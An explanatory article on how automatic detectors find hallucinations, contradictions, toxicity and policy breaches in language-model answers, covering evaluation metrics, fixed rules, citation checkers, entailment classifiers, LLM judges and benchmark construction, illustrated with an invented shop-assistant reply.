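# Automatic detection of hallucinations, contradictions, toxicity and policy violations in language model outputs

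## What do automatic checks look for, and how are they scored?

Large language models (LLMs) usually write fluently, whether or not what they write is true. Their answers can also contain an insult, or a promise that the company running the model has forbidden. A busy service sends more answers than its staff can read, so developers add detectors, which are software that examines the answers and flags possible faults. A detector may be a fixed rule (such as a list of banned words), a small classifier trained on labelled examples, or a second LLM instructed to look for errors, which researchers call an LLM judge.

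This invented example contains most of the faults that detectors look for. A shop gives its LLM customer-service assistant a document, "Refunds are available within 30 days with a receipt", and a policy, "Never promise compensation". A customer who has lost a receipt asks for a refund, and the assistant replies with five sentences.

| Sentence in the answer | Verdict from the document | Fault |
|---|---|---|
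| Refunds last 60 days. | Contradicted | Unfaithful to the document |
| Your 30-day limit has passed. | Partly supported, partly undetermined | Contradicts the sentence before it |
| Our shop opened in 1990. | Undetermined | The document cannot settle it |
| A £50 voucher is on its way to you. | Undetermined | Breaks the policy |
| Only an idiot loses a receipt. | No factual content to check | Toxic |

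The faults differ in what a detector has to compare. It needs the document to catch the 60 days. It can catch the clash between 60 days and a 30-day limit from the answer alone, because the two sentences cannot both be true whatever the shop's real terms are. It needs the policy to catch the voucher. If a member of staff really did post a voucher this morning, the sentence is accurate but still breaks the rule, so even a perfect fact-checker would miss the breach. The insult makes no claim that a document could confirm or refute. Developers often use guard models, which are trained to classify prompts or outputs as allowed or forbidden, to detect policy breaches and abuse, and use separate software for factual errors.

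### Factuality and faithfulness

"Hallucination" is the usual word for factual errors. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces how its meaning widened from text that the model's input did not support to false statements in general. Both meanings are still in use, so a hallucination is a statement that is false or that the available evidence does not support.

Researchers distinguish factuality from faithfulness. A statement is factual if it agrees with established facts about the world, and faithful if the document supplied to the model supports it, whether or not it is true. Suppose the shop extended its refund period to 60 days last week, but the document still says 30. The statement "Refunds last 60 days" would be factual but unfaithful, while an assistant that answered "30 days" would be faithful but wrong.

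A verdict therefore only makes sense relative to some body of evidence. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how benchmarks for hallucination detectors differ, allows three verdicts: the evidence supports a statement, contradicts it, or leaves it undetermined. The refund document leaves the 1990 opening date undetermined, but the company register would support or contradict it.

Much confusion comes from treating "undetermined" as "contradicted". *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) defines the difference formally. $R \models c$ means that the evidence $R$ is enough to establish a claim $c$, and $R \models \neg c$ means that the evidence contradicts it. A faithfulness rule flags an answer if it contains any claim for which $R \not\models c$. A factual-correctness rule flags it only if some claim has $R \models \neg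 c$, or if some specific detail such as a date, name or number is false. Suppose an answer gives the refund terms correctly and adds that the shop opened in 1990, which is true but not established by the evidence. The faithfulness rule flags this answer and the factual-correctness rule passes it.

The choice of rule can greatly change what a detector flags. Valjakka and colleagues collected human labels of factual correctness for 900 answers to general-knowledge questions, then asked LLM judges to label the same answers under differently worded instructions. Mistral-7B, a small model, wrote 300 of the answers, and the human annotator judged 147 of those correct. With a faithfulness-style instruction, the judge GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 144 of the 147. With an instruction that separated absence from contradiction, it wrongly flagged only 40 but missed 17 faulty answers, up from none. Claude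 Opus 4.7's wrong flags on the same set fell only from 28 to 24, so part of the effect depends on how a particular model interprets an ambiguous instruction.

The strict rule can still be reasonable. The reference answers in that experiment were very short, so almost any elaboration went beyond them. A shop that wants its assistant to keep to the refund document may well want the opening date flagged.

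Some authors use "faithfulness" more broadly. *A Systematic Literature Review on Hallucination Detection Methods in LLMs* (Bestetti, Zhang and Stefanidis, 2026) includes obedience to the user's instructions and internal coherence. Under that definition, the clash between 60 and 30 days would be a faithfulness error too. Of the 50 studies reviewed, 37 dealt with factuality, 12 with faithfulness and one with both. There were fewer faithfulness studies partly because the review excluded methods that check an answer against a supplied document.

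### Whole answers, claims and spans

A detector can judge the whole answer, judge each claim separately, or mark the exact words that are wrong. A whole-answer check on the shop's reply returns a single flag, which is enough to stop the message but doesn't show which part to fix.

Claim checking splits the answer into single statements and checks each separately, so the score depends on how the answer is split. "Your 30-day limit has passed" claims both that a 30-day limit applies, which the document supports, and that it has passed, which depends on a purchase date the document lacks. A detector that separates the two finds five claims in the reply (the insult contains none), one of them supported, and scores it 20%. A detector that keeps the sentence whole finds four claims, none supported, and scores the same reply 0%. Belikova and Rykov therefore treat the splitting as part of the detector,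 and warn against comparing claim-level scores from systems that split differently.

Span checking marks the faulty words themselves, which is difficult because reasonable people draw the boundaries in different places. One annotator marks "60", another "60 days", and another the full sentence. Belikova and Rykov examined 6,280 pairs of differing annotations in Mu-SHROOM, a test set that keeps several annotators' marks for each answer. In 22% of the pairs, one annotator's marks were inside the other's.

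When a detector's mark only partly matches the reference, its score depends on the scoring rule. If the detector marks "60" and the reference is "60 days", a rule that requires identical boundaries gives it zero. Character overlap (the number of characters marked in both, divided by the number marked in either) gives 2/7, or 0.29. A rule that accepts any mark inside the reference gives full credit, but it would also give full credit for marking only the "6". When Belikova and Rykov scored each human annotator against the majority of the others, the average was 0.56 under character overlap but 0.29 under identical boundaries, so the stricter rule would make humans look like poor detectors.

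Fine-grained results are easy to convert into a verdict on the whole answer, since one bad span makes the answer bad, but a flag on the whole answer doesn't show that "60" is the problem.

### Where the detector sits

A detector can check an answer before the user sees it, or afterwards in stored logs. Checking first is safer but slower. Chat services usually stream their answers, showing words as the model produces them. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a report on a guard model for streamed text, points out that holding back a whole answer to check it loses the speed that streaming was meant to provide. Checking finished answers is better suited to auditing logs.

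A middle course is to hold back each sentence only until it is complete and has been checked. The guard in *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, sits between model and user and can either work this way or wait for the complete answer. In the shop's case, sentence-by-sentence checking could stop the insult in time. It would do less well with the contradiction, because a detector without the document has no reason to stop "Refunds last 60 days" before the model writes the sentence that conflicts with it.

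Developers use several detectors in sequence to reduce computing costs. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes using small, fast classifiers, tuned to miss little, to find content on subjects like biology and self-harm, which a slower model then reasons about. In some cases the slower model runs while the conversation continues, so the user doesn't have to wait and the company can still intervene. Even with this arrangement, safety reasoning used up to 16% of total computing in some of OpenAI's launches.

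When a check flags an answer, the software can block it, rewrite it, show it with a warning, or send it to a person. AWS's *GuardrailContextualGroundingFilter*, a reference page for one of Amazon's checking tools, lists a score threshold and two possible actions: replace the answer with a preset message, or only record the detection. Microsoft documents a feature that corrects the faulty detail, for example by changing a product name from "v2.1" to "v2.2" to match the source text. *Carolina Guide* (2026) presents an assistant for academic policy questions that automatically corrects minor violations, rejects major ones, and logs every event.

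The shop could use all four actions on one reply. Changing 60 to 30 is an easy rewrite, the insult should never go out, and the opening date could carry a note that it is unverified. A person probably needs to check whether the voucher exists.

### What the detector needs to see

Detectors also differ in how much access they need to the model that wrote the answer.

Text-only ("black-box") detectors use only what the model writes, though they may ask it the same question several times and compare the replies. "Gray-box" methods use token probabilities. At every step, an LLM assigns a probability to each possible next token. If "60" had a probability of 0.40 and "30" had 0.38, the model came close to writing "30" instead, which the finished sentence doesn't show. "White-box" methods use internal activations, the numbers that the network computes while it processes the text. The detector is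 often a probe, a small classifier trained on those numbers. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) presents a probe that estimates both safety and hallucination risk while the model is still generating its answer.

Access limits who can use what. According to *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (2026), activations are usually available only to someone who hosts the model, commercial services commonly expose token probabilities, and text-only methods work with any model at all. This probably explains why 34 of the 50 studies in the review by Bestetti and colleagues used text alone. (They count token probabilities as white-box, as do Belikova and Rykov, so the labels need some care.)

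Text-only detectors have the same kind of access to the model, but they can use different evidence. One might compare the reply with the refund document, while another might only check whether the assistant gives the same reply twice. The second would miss the error if the assistant wrongly said "60 days" every time.

### Precision, recall and the false-positive rate

Suppose the shop tests a detector on 1,000 answers, of which 100 are faulty. The detector flags 120 answers. Of these, 80 are faulty (true positives, TP) and 40 are sound (false positives, FP). It has missed 20 faulty answers (false negatives, FN) and correctly passed 860 sound ones (true negatives, TN). Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, give the standard formulas:

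$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} = \frac{80}{120} = 0.67$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} = \frac{80}{100} = 0.80$$

$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN} = \frac{40}{900} = 0.044$$

Precision is the share of flagged items that are faulty, recall is the share of faulty items that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of sound items that it flags. People often confuse precision with the false-positive rate. Here the detector flags only 4.4% of sound answers, yet a third of its flags are wrong because sound answers far outnumber faulty ones. Precision falls further as faults become rarer, even if the detector stays the same.

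Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 94% in this test, but a detector that never flags anything would score 90%. Two other measures are common. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $2 \times 0.67 \times 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80) = 0.73$. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of sound items correctly passed, here $(0.80 + 0.956)/2 = 0.88$, compared with 0.50 for a detector that never flags anything.

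### AUROC

Most detectors produce a score, and the developer picks a threshold above which the score counts as a flag. A lower threshold catches more faults and raises more false alarms. Plotting recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic curve, and AUROC is the area under it. The area has a simpler meaning, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(\text{score of a random faulty item} > \text{score of a random sound item})$$

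If a check scores two faulty answers 0.9 and 0.4, and three sound ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six pairs of one faulty and one sound answer. AUROC is the share of these pairs in which the faulty answer scores higher, which here is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

AUROC does not depend on the threshold or on how common faults are. Richardson and colleagues consider this its great merit because it allows comparison across datasets with different shares of faulty items. However, AUROC does not show how many flags will be false alarms. In one of their simulations, the same point on the same curve meant a precision of 0.87 when one item in ten was positive and 0.39 when one in a hundred was. For this reason, *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, a clinical prediction study, reports average precision (the area under the curve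 of precision against recall) alongside AUROC.

Researchers can also use AUROC to test whether deeper access to a model improves detection. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 hallucination detectors on 17 datasets. On answers from Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, text-only detectors, those using token probabilities and those using activations each averaged about 0.66. Within the activation group, one method reached 0.75 and another only 0.57. On Qwen3-8B, the text-only group averaged 0.61, against 0.65 for each of the others. Access to activations seems to raise the best achievable score, but it doesn't make a weak method perform well. Methods that need several fresh answers to each question consistently require more computation.

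### Cohen's kappa

Precision and recall treat one set of labels as correct. Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree, after subtracting the agreement that chance would produce. The raters can be two people, or a person and a detector. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, give the formula

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ the share expected if each rater handed out labels at random, but at their own usual rate.

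Two raters each mark 10% of items faulty, and they agree on 90% of items. By chance they would both say "faulty" on $0.1 \times 0.1 = 1\%$ of items and both say "sound" on $0.9 \times 0.9 = 81\%$, so $p_e = 0.82$. Kappa is $(0.90 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82) = 0.44$.

The 90% figure overstates how well the raters agreed on faults, because most of the agreement was on items that both passed. Out of 100 items, both raters passed 85 and both marked five as faulty. Each also marked five that the other passed, so they agreed on only five of the 15 items that either marked faulty. When positive cases (here, items marked faulty) are rare, Vanbelle and colleagues recommend reporting agreement on them separately, which gives $2 \times 5/(10 + 10) = 50\%$.

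Kappa also helps identify detectors that flag nearly everything. When GPT-5.4 judged the Mistral-7B answers under the faithfulness-style instruction, it matched the human label 52% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.02. Under the factual-correctness instruction, its kappa was 0.62. Two human annotators reached a kappa of 0.81 on a sample of 300 answers from all three models in that study.

All these measures except kappa need reference labels, the judgements against which researchers score a detector. Even with kappa, researchers comparing a detector with a person usually treat the person's judgements as the reference. Reference labels normally come from people, and their errors count against the detector. For example, if an annotator overlooks the voucher and the detector flags it, the flag counts as a false positive. In *OpenHalDet*, GPT-4o-mini assigned the labels, so its AUROC figures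 measure agreement with GPT-4o-mini, even where that model was wrong.

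## What can fixed rules catch?

A fixed rule is ordinary software that applies a specific test to an answer, such as whether it contains a certain word or whether a web address in it exists. Rules run quickly and take little compute, and a developer can see exactly why an answer failed. But each rule tests something much narrower than whether the answer is right, so an answer can pass and still be wrong.

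### Words, patterns and formats

The simplest rule splits an answer into words and checks each one against a list of blocked words. If the shop's list contains "idiot", the rule blocks "Only an idiot loses a receipt", but it also wrongly blocks "Please don't call yourself an idiot". Passing the check shows only that an answer contains none of the listed words, so "Only a fool loses a receipt" gets through if nobody listed "fool".

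A pattern matches text of a given form, such as a pound sign followed by digits, rather than a particular word. This pattern catches a promised £50 voucher, but it also matches "Your jacket cost £50" and misses a promise that names no amount, such as "We'll send you something to make up for it".

Schema validation checks structure. When an LLM's output goes to another program, the developer writes a schema that lists the required fields and the type of value each may hold. Suppose the shop's assistant must fill in a field called "refund_days" with a whole number. The validator rejects "sixty" but accepts 60, even though the refund document says 30. The shop could catch this error by setting a maximum of 30, but someone would have to copy that limit from the refund document into the schema and update it whenever the terms changed.

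### Numbers and names

Another rule extracts every number or name from the answer and looks for it in the source. The table shows a number check, the word list and the pattern applied to the shop's reply.

| Sentence in the answer | Word list | Pound-sign pattern | Number check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds last 60 days. | Pass | Pass | Flag |
| Your 30-day limit has passed. | Pass | Pass | Pass |
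| Our shop opened in 1990. | Pass | Pass | Flag |
| A £50 voucher is on its way to you. | Pass | Flag | Flag |
| Only an idiot loses a receipt. | Flag | Pass | Pass |

Three simple rules flag four of the five sentences, but the number check is unreliable. It flags the opening date whether or not the date is true, and it would pass the voucher if the assistant left out the amount. It also passes "Refunds are available within 30 days without a receipt", which reverses the shop's terms. It raises a false alarm when the assistant correctly tells a customer who bought something on 1 March to return it by 31 March, because neither date is in the document.

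### A monitor for agents

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested rules like these on agents, which are LLMs that carry out requests by calling software tools. The tools were simulated calendars, weather services, medical records and shops. A monitor that made no model calls could stop the agent, leaving the task unanswered, after a second error from a tool or from schema validation of a tool call, or when the final answer contained a number that no tool had returned. The monitor also logged expressions of uncertainty but did not act on them.

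Each model ran the same tasks with and without the monitor. On 600 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, the error rule stopped 139. Without the monitor, the model got 85% of those wrong, compared with 56% of all tasks, so the rule picked out bad cases. The number rule stopped 62 tasks, but the unmonitored model got only 24% of those wrong, so stopping tasks at random would have been more precise. The number rule did poorly partly because its pattern also matched list numbering and parts of dates.

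Stopping always reduces wrong answers, because a stopped task can't produce one. Gurram therefore compared the monitor with random stopping at the same rate. The last two columns give wrong answers as a share of all tasks. The last three models are open-weight (anyone can download them).

| Model | Tasks answered | Precision of stops | Base error rate | Wrong, with monitor | Wrong, random stopping |
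|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.5% | 0.66 | 0.56 | 32.8% | 37.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.7% | 0.45 | 0.55 | 31.3% | 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.0% | 0.30 | 0.45 | 37.0% | 32.9% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 86.7% | 0.40 | 0.43 | 39.0% | 37.3% |

For GPT-4o-mini, wrong answers fell by 23 percentage points, but only about four of those points came from choosing the right tasks to stop. On the open-weight models, the monitor did no better than chance.

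Even the GPT-4o-mini result depended on poor labels. The scoring method accepted any answer that shared a few words with a stored reference, and most references described the task ("Weather analysis for Mumbai") without giving the correct result. Gurram rescored 475 of the tasks with a stricter program that recomputed what the tools should have returned. The unmonitored model got 70% of these tasks wrong, but only 54% of the monitor's stops were on tasks it got wrong. That was 100 tasks, compared with the 130 expected from stopping the same number of tasks at random. Some of this shortfall is noise, since two identical runs of the model disagree on about 15% of labels, but Gurram withdrew an earlier claim that the monitor reduced hallucination on every tool-calling model.

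The error rule also succeeded partly because the test prompts did not tell the agents which arguments each tool accepted, which led to malformed calls. In a replay with that information in the prompts, the rule fired in only 2.7% of runs, and the monitor as a whole did worse than random.

The error rule did not detect well-formed mistakes. In another experiment, Gurram replaced one correct argument in a call with a wrong one of the same type, for example Manchester instead of London. The share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%, but the error rule fired in 3.2% of the altered runs it was tried on and 3.5% of the unaltered ones. A rule that compares the city in the call with the city in the user's request would target this mistake.

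The stricter scoring program was a set of fixed rules. Its scores differed from the majority judgment of three human annotators on 18 answers, and the recomputed tool results supported the program in 16 of these cases and the annotators in none. But the program could compare answers against the correct results, which a monitor in live use normally lacks.

### Finding out why a rule failed

One argument for rules is that developers can find the cause of a failure and fix it. Anyone who reads the number rule's false alarms will see that it flags list numbering, and can rewrite the pattern. When an LLM judge gives a wrong verdict, it is hard to tell whether the cause is the wording of its prompt, a misread passage or something it learned in training.

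In a small simulation, a rule-based source checker gave every citation 100 points, subtracted penalties for old sources, suspicious web domains and conspiracy-related wording, and rejected citations that fell below a threshold. In a run with about 48 genuine citations and 52 fabricated ones, it rejected 19, all of them fabricated, for a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.37. A developer could see from the log that the other 33 fabricated citations passed because no wording rule had fired and the penalties for age and domain were too small, and could respond by adding a lookup or changing the threshold. The perfect precision is weak evidence of how the checker would perform in real use, because the fabricated entries were handmade and the rules targeted conspicuous misinformation.

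### Looking things up in a registry

Registry lookups check an output against outside evidence. Software can search for a cited paper in a scholarly index, a court case in a case-law database, or a software package in the registry that distributes it. It can also request a web address to check whether it returns a page.

A successful lookup proves only that something with that name or address exists. A real court case may have decided the opposite of what the answer claims, and a web page may have changed. Anyone can register an unused package name, including an attacker who has noticed that LLMs keep inventing it. A failed lookup doesn't prove that the model invented the source, since pages move and indexes omit many theses and reports.

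Fabricated citations suit this method best because a reference has several parts that software can compare with a record. Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, describe a checker in which an LLM splits each reference into fields and a fixed formula compares them with the closest papers in the index Semantic Scholar:

$$S = 0.60\,s_t + 0.25\,s_a + 0.15\,s_j$$

Here $s_t$, $s_a$ and $s_j$ are the similarities of the title, authors and journal, each from 0 to 100. A score of 80 or more means "verified", 60 to 79 "partial", and anything lower "likely hallucinated". A fake reference with a real paper's title but entirely wrong authors and journal scores 60, so it counts as "partial".

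The checker labelled 66 of 100 known fake references as likely hallucinated, 28 as partial and six as verified. The references came from papers accepted at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The partial group had an average title similarity of 94 but an average author similarity of 8, so a check on titles alone would have passed most of them. The test included no genuine references, so it could not measure false alarms.

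### How often citation checkers are wrong

False alarms turn out to be the main problem. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, ran five checkers on 104 references, of which 33 had problems ranging from wrong details to sources that nobody could verify. These rates follow from their counts:

| Checker | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
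| RefChecker | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| CheckIfExist | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Hallucinator | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| HalRef | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

HalRef's precision is about what random flagging would achieve on this set. The other checkers raise about one false alarm for every real problem they catch, but almost a third of the references in this set had problems, which are usually much rarer. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, found 13 fabricated references among 9,012 in surveys of LLM research, or 0.14%. At that rate, 10,000 references would contain about 14 fakes. A checker with Hallucinator's error rates would catch about 13 of them and wrongly flag some 3,900 genuine references.

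İlter had first reported a rate of 17.0% in January 2026, and corrected it that November after a reader's question. The original software extracted references from PDF files, where spaces often disappear, so its pattern for DOIs, the permanent identifiers of publications, also captured the text that followed, and the lookup failed. Of the 939 citations flagged as phantoms, 652 led to the cited work once İlter read the papers' source files, and none proved to be fabricated. A developer could therefore locate the rule's failure, but the wrong figure stood for ten months.

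The references that were actually fake were harder to catch than the original software was designed for. Two gave a real paper's correct identifier but changed its title and authors, so looking up the identifier alone would have confirmed them. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education papers, also found that most suspicious references were ordinary irregularities, though 30 were hallucinated.

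Published error rates for the same tool can differ widely. GPTZero sells a citation checker, and the company's technical report, *How does GPTZero's Hallucination Check detector work* (Shmatko and Esau), gives it a recall of 94.2% on 52 fakes, with two of 419 genuine citations called fake. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) reports an outside test in which the checker caught 67.5% of fakes and flagged 372 of 1,001 genuine citations. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that it caught 338 of 467 faulty citations from real manuscripts, or 72%.

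Part of the gap comes from different definitions of a fake. Li, Lin and Ma made their fakes by altering one detail of a real reference, such as the year, and GPTZero's scheme may treat such a change as a minor error. Hallucinator caught only 24.5% of the fakes in their test, partly because it checks references by title and authors and can miss a wrong journal or year. It also wrongly flagged 17% of genuine references from PDFs, compared with 3% from clean bibliography files.

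### Where wording varies

Exact comparison fails when two correct versions of a title differ. Shmatko and Esau give the example of "Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone" and "Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone", which are titles of the same book. But changing "Dragon" to "Golden" in "The Girl with the Dragon Tattoo" gives the title of a different work. Counting changed words or letters can't reliably separate these cases, so GPTZero's checker also uses an LLM to compare meaning.

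The same difficulty affects ordinary answers. "You have a month to return it" is, for most purposes, a fair paraphrase of the shop's 30-day return period, but a search for "30" won't find it. A model can detect the paraphrase, but it needs more computation and its mistakes are harder to trace.

CiteTracer, the checker built by Li, Lin and Ma, combines fixed rules with LLMs. The rules standardise capitals, punctuation and known abbreviations, then accept a reference if every field matches a record. LLMs classify mismatches in the remaining references as harmless variants, open questions or errors. On clean bibliography files, CiteTracer passed two of 1,156 fakes as real and labelled 34 of 1,023 genuine references as hallucinated. The team designed that test themselves, but CiteTracer also flagged 929 of 957 references that conference organisers had rejected as fabricated, and marked the other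 28 as uncertain.

### The KPMG report

In June 2026 the consulting firm KPMG withdrew an October 2025 report on businesses' use of AI agents. The bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London had all disputed the report's claims about them (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*). GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* had examined the report's 45 citations and judged five accurate. Another 28 cited real sources but altered their titles or other details, and 12 were too vague to match to any source. GPTZero attributes the errors to an AI research tool, though the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed.

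A lookup would have given KPMG good reason to check the report before publishing it, but it would not have found all the faults. GPTZero also compared 33 of the citations with the claims they were meant to support. It judged that 14 sources did not support their claims and seven did so only in part. Only one of the five citations it had judged accurate fully supported its claim. The article cited for UBS exists under the title KPMG gave, but it doesn't describe AI agents, and finding that out requires reading it.

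## How does a model check an answer against a supplied document?

Checking whether a source supports a statement, such as KPMG's claim about UBS, requires software that can handle meaning, usually a language model. Most of these checks test for entailment, which means that the statement must be true if the document is true.

### Entailment classifiers

An entailment classifier takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis. It outputs the probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"), which add up to 1. To check an answer, a developer supplies the document as the premise and a sentence of the answer as the hypothesis. With the shop's refund document and "Refunds last 60 days", a good classifier might give 0.01 for entailment, 0.96 for contradiction and 0.03 for neutral. "Our shop opened in 1990" should score high on neutral. A rule that flags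 low entailment catches both sentences, while one that flags high contradiction catches only the first.

Researchers trained the early entailment classifiers mostly on pairs of single sentences, and these models did badly when the premise was a whole document. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a four-sentence document and a three-sentence summary. The classifier gave a probability of 0.91 that the document entailed the summary, although nothing in the document supported the summary's last sentence.

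Their solution was to compare every sentence of the document with every sentence of the summary. Suppose the shop's document also contains the sentence "Exchanges are available within 60 days", and the assistant replies, "Refunds last 60 days. You will need a receipt." The entailment scores might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Document sentence | "Refunds last 60 days." | "You will need a receipt." |
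|---|---|---|
| Refunds are available within 30 days with a receipt. | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Exchanges are available within 60 days. | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Highest score | 0.07 | 0.95 |

A classifier that reads the whole document at once could wrongly accept the claim of a 60-day refund, because "refunds" and "60 days" both appear in the document. Neither sentence supports the claim on its own.

The simpler version of SummaC takes the highest score in each column and averages them. The average here is 0.51, so the answer would narrowly pass a threshold of 0.5. In the example from Laban and colleagues, a summary with one unsupported sentence out of three still scored 0.67. A developer who wants to stop any unsupported sentence can replace the average with the lowest of these scores, here 0.07.

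The highest score in a column may be wrong, so a second version of SummaC uses all the scores in the column. It counts how many fall into each of 50 ranges and learns how much weight to give each range. This version reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4% on six collections of summaries, compared with 72.1% for the simpler version.

The benefit of splitting the texts depended on the underlying classifier. One trained on a single standard dataset scored 56.4% with whole texts and 73.5% when it compared two document sentences with one summary sentence at a time. Another, trained on additional data, scored 72.1% with whole texts and 74.7% with splitting.

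### Small checkers trained on synthetic errors

Comparing a claim with one sentence at a time fails when the support for the claim is spread over several sentences. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) built training data for this problem. The researchers had GPT-3.5 split human-written claims into separate facts. For each fact, GPT-4 then wrote two sentences that establish it only in combination. If the fact is "Ana returned the coat within three weeks", the two sentences might be "Ana bought the coat on 1 March" and "She brought it back on 20 March".

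GPT-4 then wrote a passage containing all the sentences, which gave an example of a supported claim. It wrote the passage again without one of the sentences, producing a very similar text that no longer supported the claim. GPT-4 also checked that the remaining information did not establish the missing fact in some other way. A model trained on both passages has to learn that the purchase date matters.

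Another procedure started from real documents, so that the checker's input would include prose GPT-4 had not written. GPT-4 summarised a section in one sentence. The researchers then deleted the section's sentences one by one, and GPT-4 judged whether the rest still supported each fact in the summary.

The two procedures yielded 14,000 examples. The researchers added 21,000 difficult ones from an existing entailment dataset and trained Flan-T5, a model with 770 million parameters, on the combined set. The checker gives each claim a score and treats claims that score above 0.5 as supported. It does not distinguish contradicted claims from undetermined ones. In 2024 it reached a balanced accuracy of 74.7% on about 13,000 claims, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. The computing cost $0.24, compared with $107 for GPT-4.

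The software company Vectara offers a smaller checker, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM). The open version has 110 million parameters, according to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025). Vectara keeps most details of the model's training confidential. The company uses HHEM to rank more than 130 LLMs by how often their summaries contain hallucinations, so the checker's mistakes affect the published rates.

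### Taggers that mark words

MiniCheck and HHEM return a score without showing which words are at fault. LettuceDetect (Kovács and Recski, 2025) gives each token of the answer its own probability of being unsupported. It uses ModernBERT, an encoder model that reads text in both directions and doesn't generate any. It takes the document, question and answer together, up to a combined 4,096 tokens.

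The model learned from real answers in which people had marked the unsupported words, and its training error included only its predictions for the answer's tokens. The software joins neighbouring tokens into a span if each has a probability above 0.5 of being unsupported. For "Refunds last 60 days", the probabilities might be 0.02, 0.08, 0.97 and 0.74, so the software would mark "60 days". The larger of the model's two versions has 396 million parameters, and the two process roughly 30 to 60 answers per second on one graphics processor.

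In *Beyond Document Grounding*, Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) trained a successor with 2 billion parameters that writes out the faulty spans instead of scoring tokens. They trained it on ordinary documents, program code, software logs and tables. They created most of the errors by having an LLM alter a small part of a correct answer, so they knew exactly where each error was.

### LLM judges

The monitoring company Datadog sells a service that includes an LLM judge, and Biswas and Vernier, in *Detecting hallucinations with LLM-as-a-judge*, explain how it works. Their judge fills in a form (a "rubric") listing every point on which the answer seems to disagree with the document. For each point it has to quote the relevant words from both texts and name the type of disagreement. A completed form for the shop might contain:

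| Quote from the document | Quote from the answer | Type |
|---|---|---|
| "within 30 days" | "Refunds last 60 days" | Contradiction |
| Nothing relevant | "Our shop opened in 1990" | Unsupported |
| "with a receipt" | "You'll need proof of purchase" | Agreement |

The last row is there because an LLM writes its output in order and can't delete a row it has started. If the judge copies out both quotes and they turn out to agree, it can label the point "agreement", which the software ignores. The quotes help keep the judge's decision based on the text and let a human reviewer see what triggered the flag.

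Datadog splits the check into two model calls. In the first, the judge reasons freely, with instructions to criticise its own findings and consider other readings. A smaller model then copies the result into a fixed format, which software enforces by giving zero probability to any token that would break it. Biswas and Vernier separate the steps because a strict format can hinder reasoning.

Ordinary code flags the answer if the form contains a disagreement of a type that the customer has selected. A customer who selects only contradictions would get a flag for the 60 days but not for 1990. Other systems produce a graded score, such as the share of claims that the document supports or the probability that the judge assigns to the word "Yes" when asked whether anything is unsupported.

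### How researchers built the test sets

Most published scores for these detectors come from a few collections of labelled answers. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) built one of these, *RAGTruth*, by collecting 17,790 answers from six LLMs on 2,965 tasks. The models answered everyday questions from three retrieved passages, described restaurants and bars from structured data, and summarised news. Two annotators with degrees in English, communications or a related field marked the unsupported words in each answer, and answers where their marks differed considerably got a third review. The two annotators agreed on 91.8% of whole answers and 78.8% of spans.

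The labels separate conflicts with the source from additions that have no basis in it, and obvious cases from subtle ones. An addition that may well be true still counts as a hallucination, but it carries an extra tag so other researchers can exclude it. The six models all date from 2023 or earlier, and 43% of their answers contained a hallucination. The rate was 69% for the restaurant descriptions, partly because models often treated an empty field as "no".

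Tang and colleagues tested MiniCheck on LLM-AggreFact, a collection they made by combining ten existing datasets in which people had judged whether a document supported a claim. RAGTruth later became the eleventh dataset. Nearly all the claims come from language model output, without artificially inserted errors. The test portion now holds 29,320 claims. The public leaderboard averages balanced accuracy over the eleven datasets, so RAGTruth, with 16,371 claims, has the same weight as the smallest dataset, with 358.

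Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) made the *FaithBench* benchmark deliberately hard by running five popular detectors on summaries by ten LLMs and keeping groups of summaries on which the detectors often disagreed. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists, labelled 660 summaries. They could label a hallucination "unwanted", "benign" (absent from the source, but supported by general knowledge or logic) or "questionable" (a matter of opinion). Working independently, the annotators sometimes agreed no better than chance. After discussion, their agreement on whether a summary was consistent or unwanted reached 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

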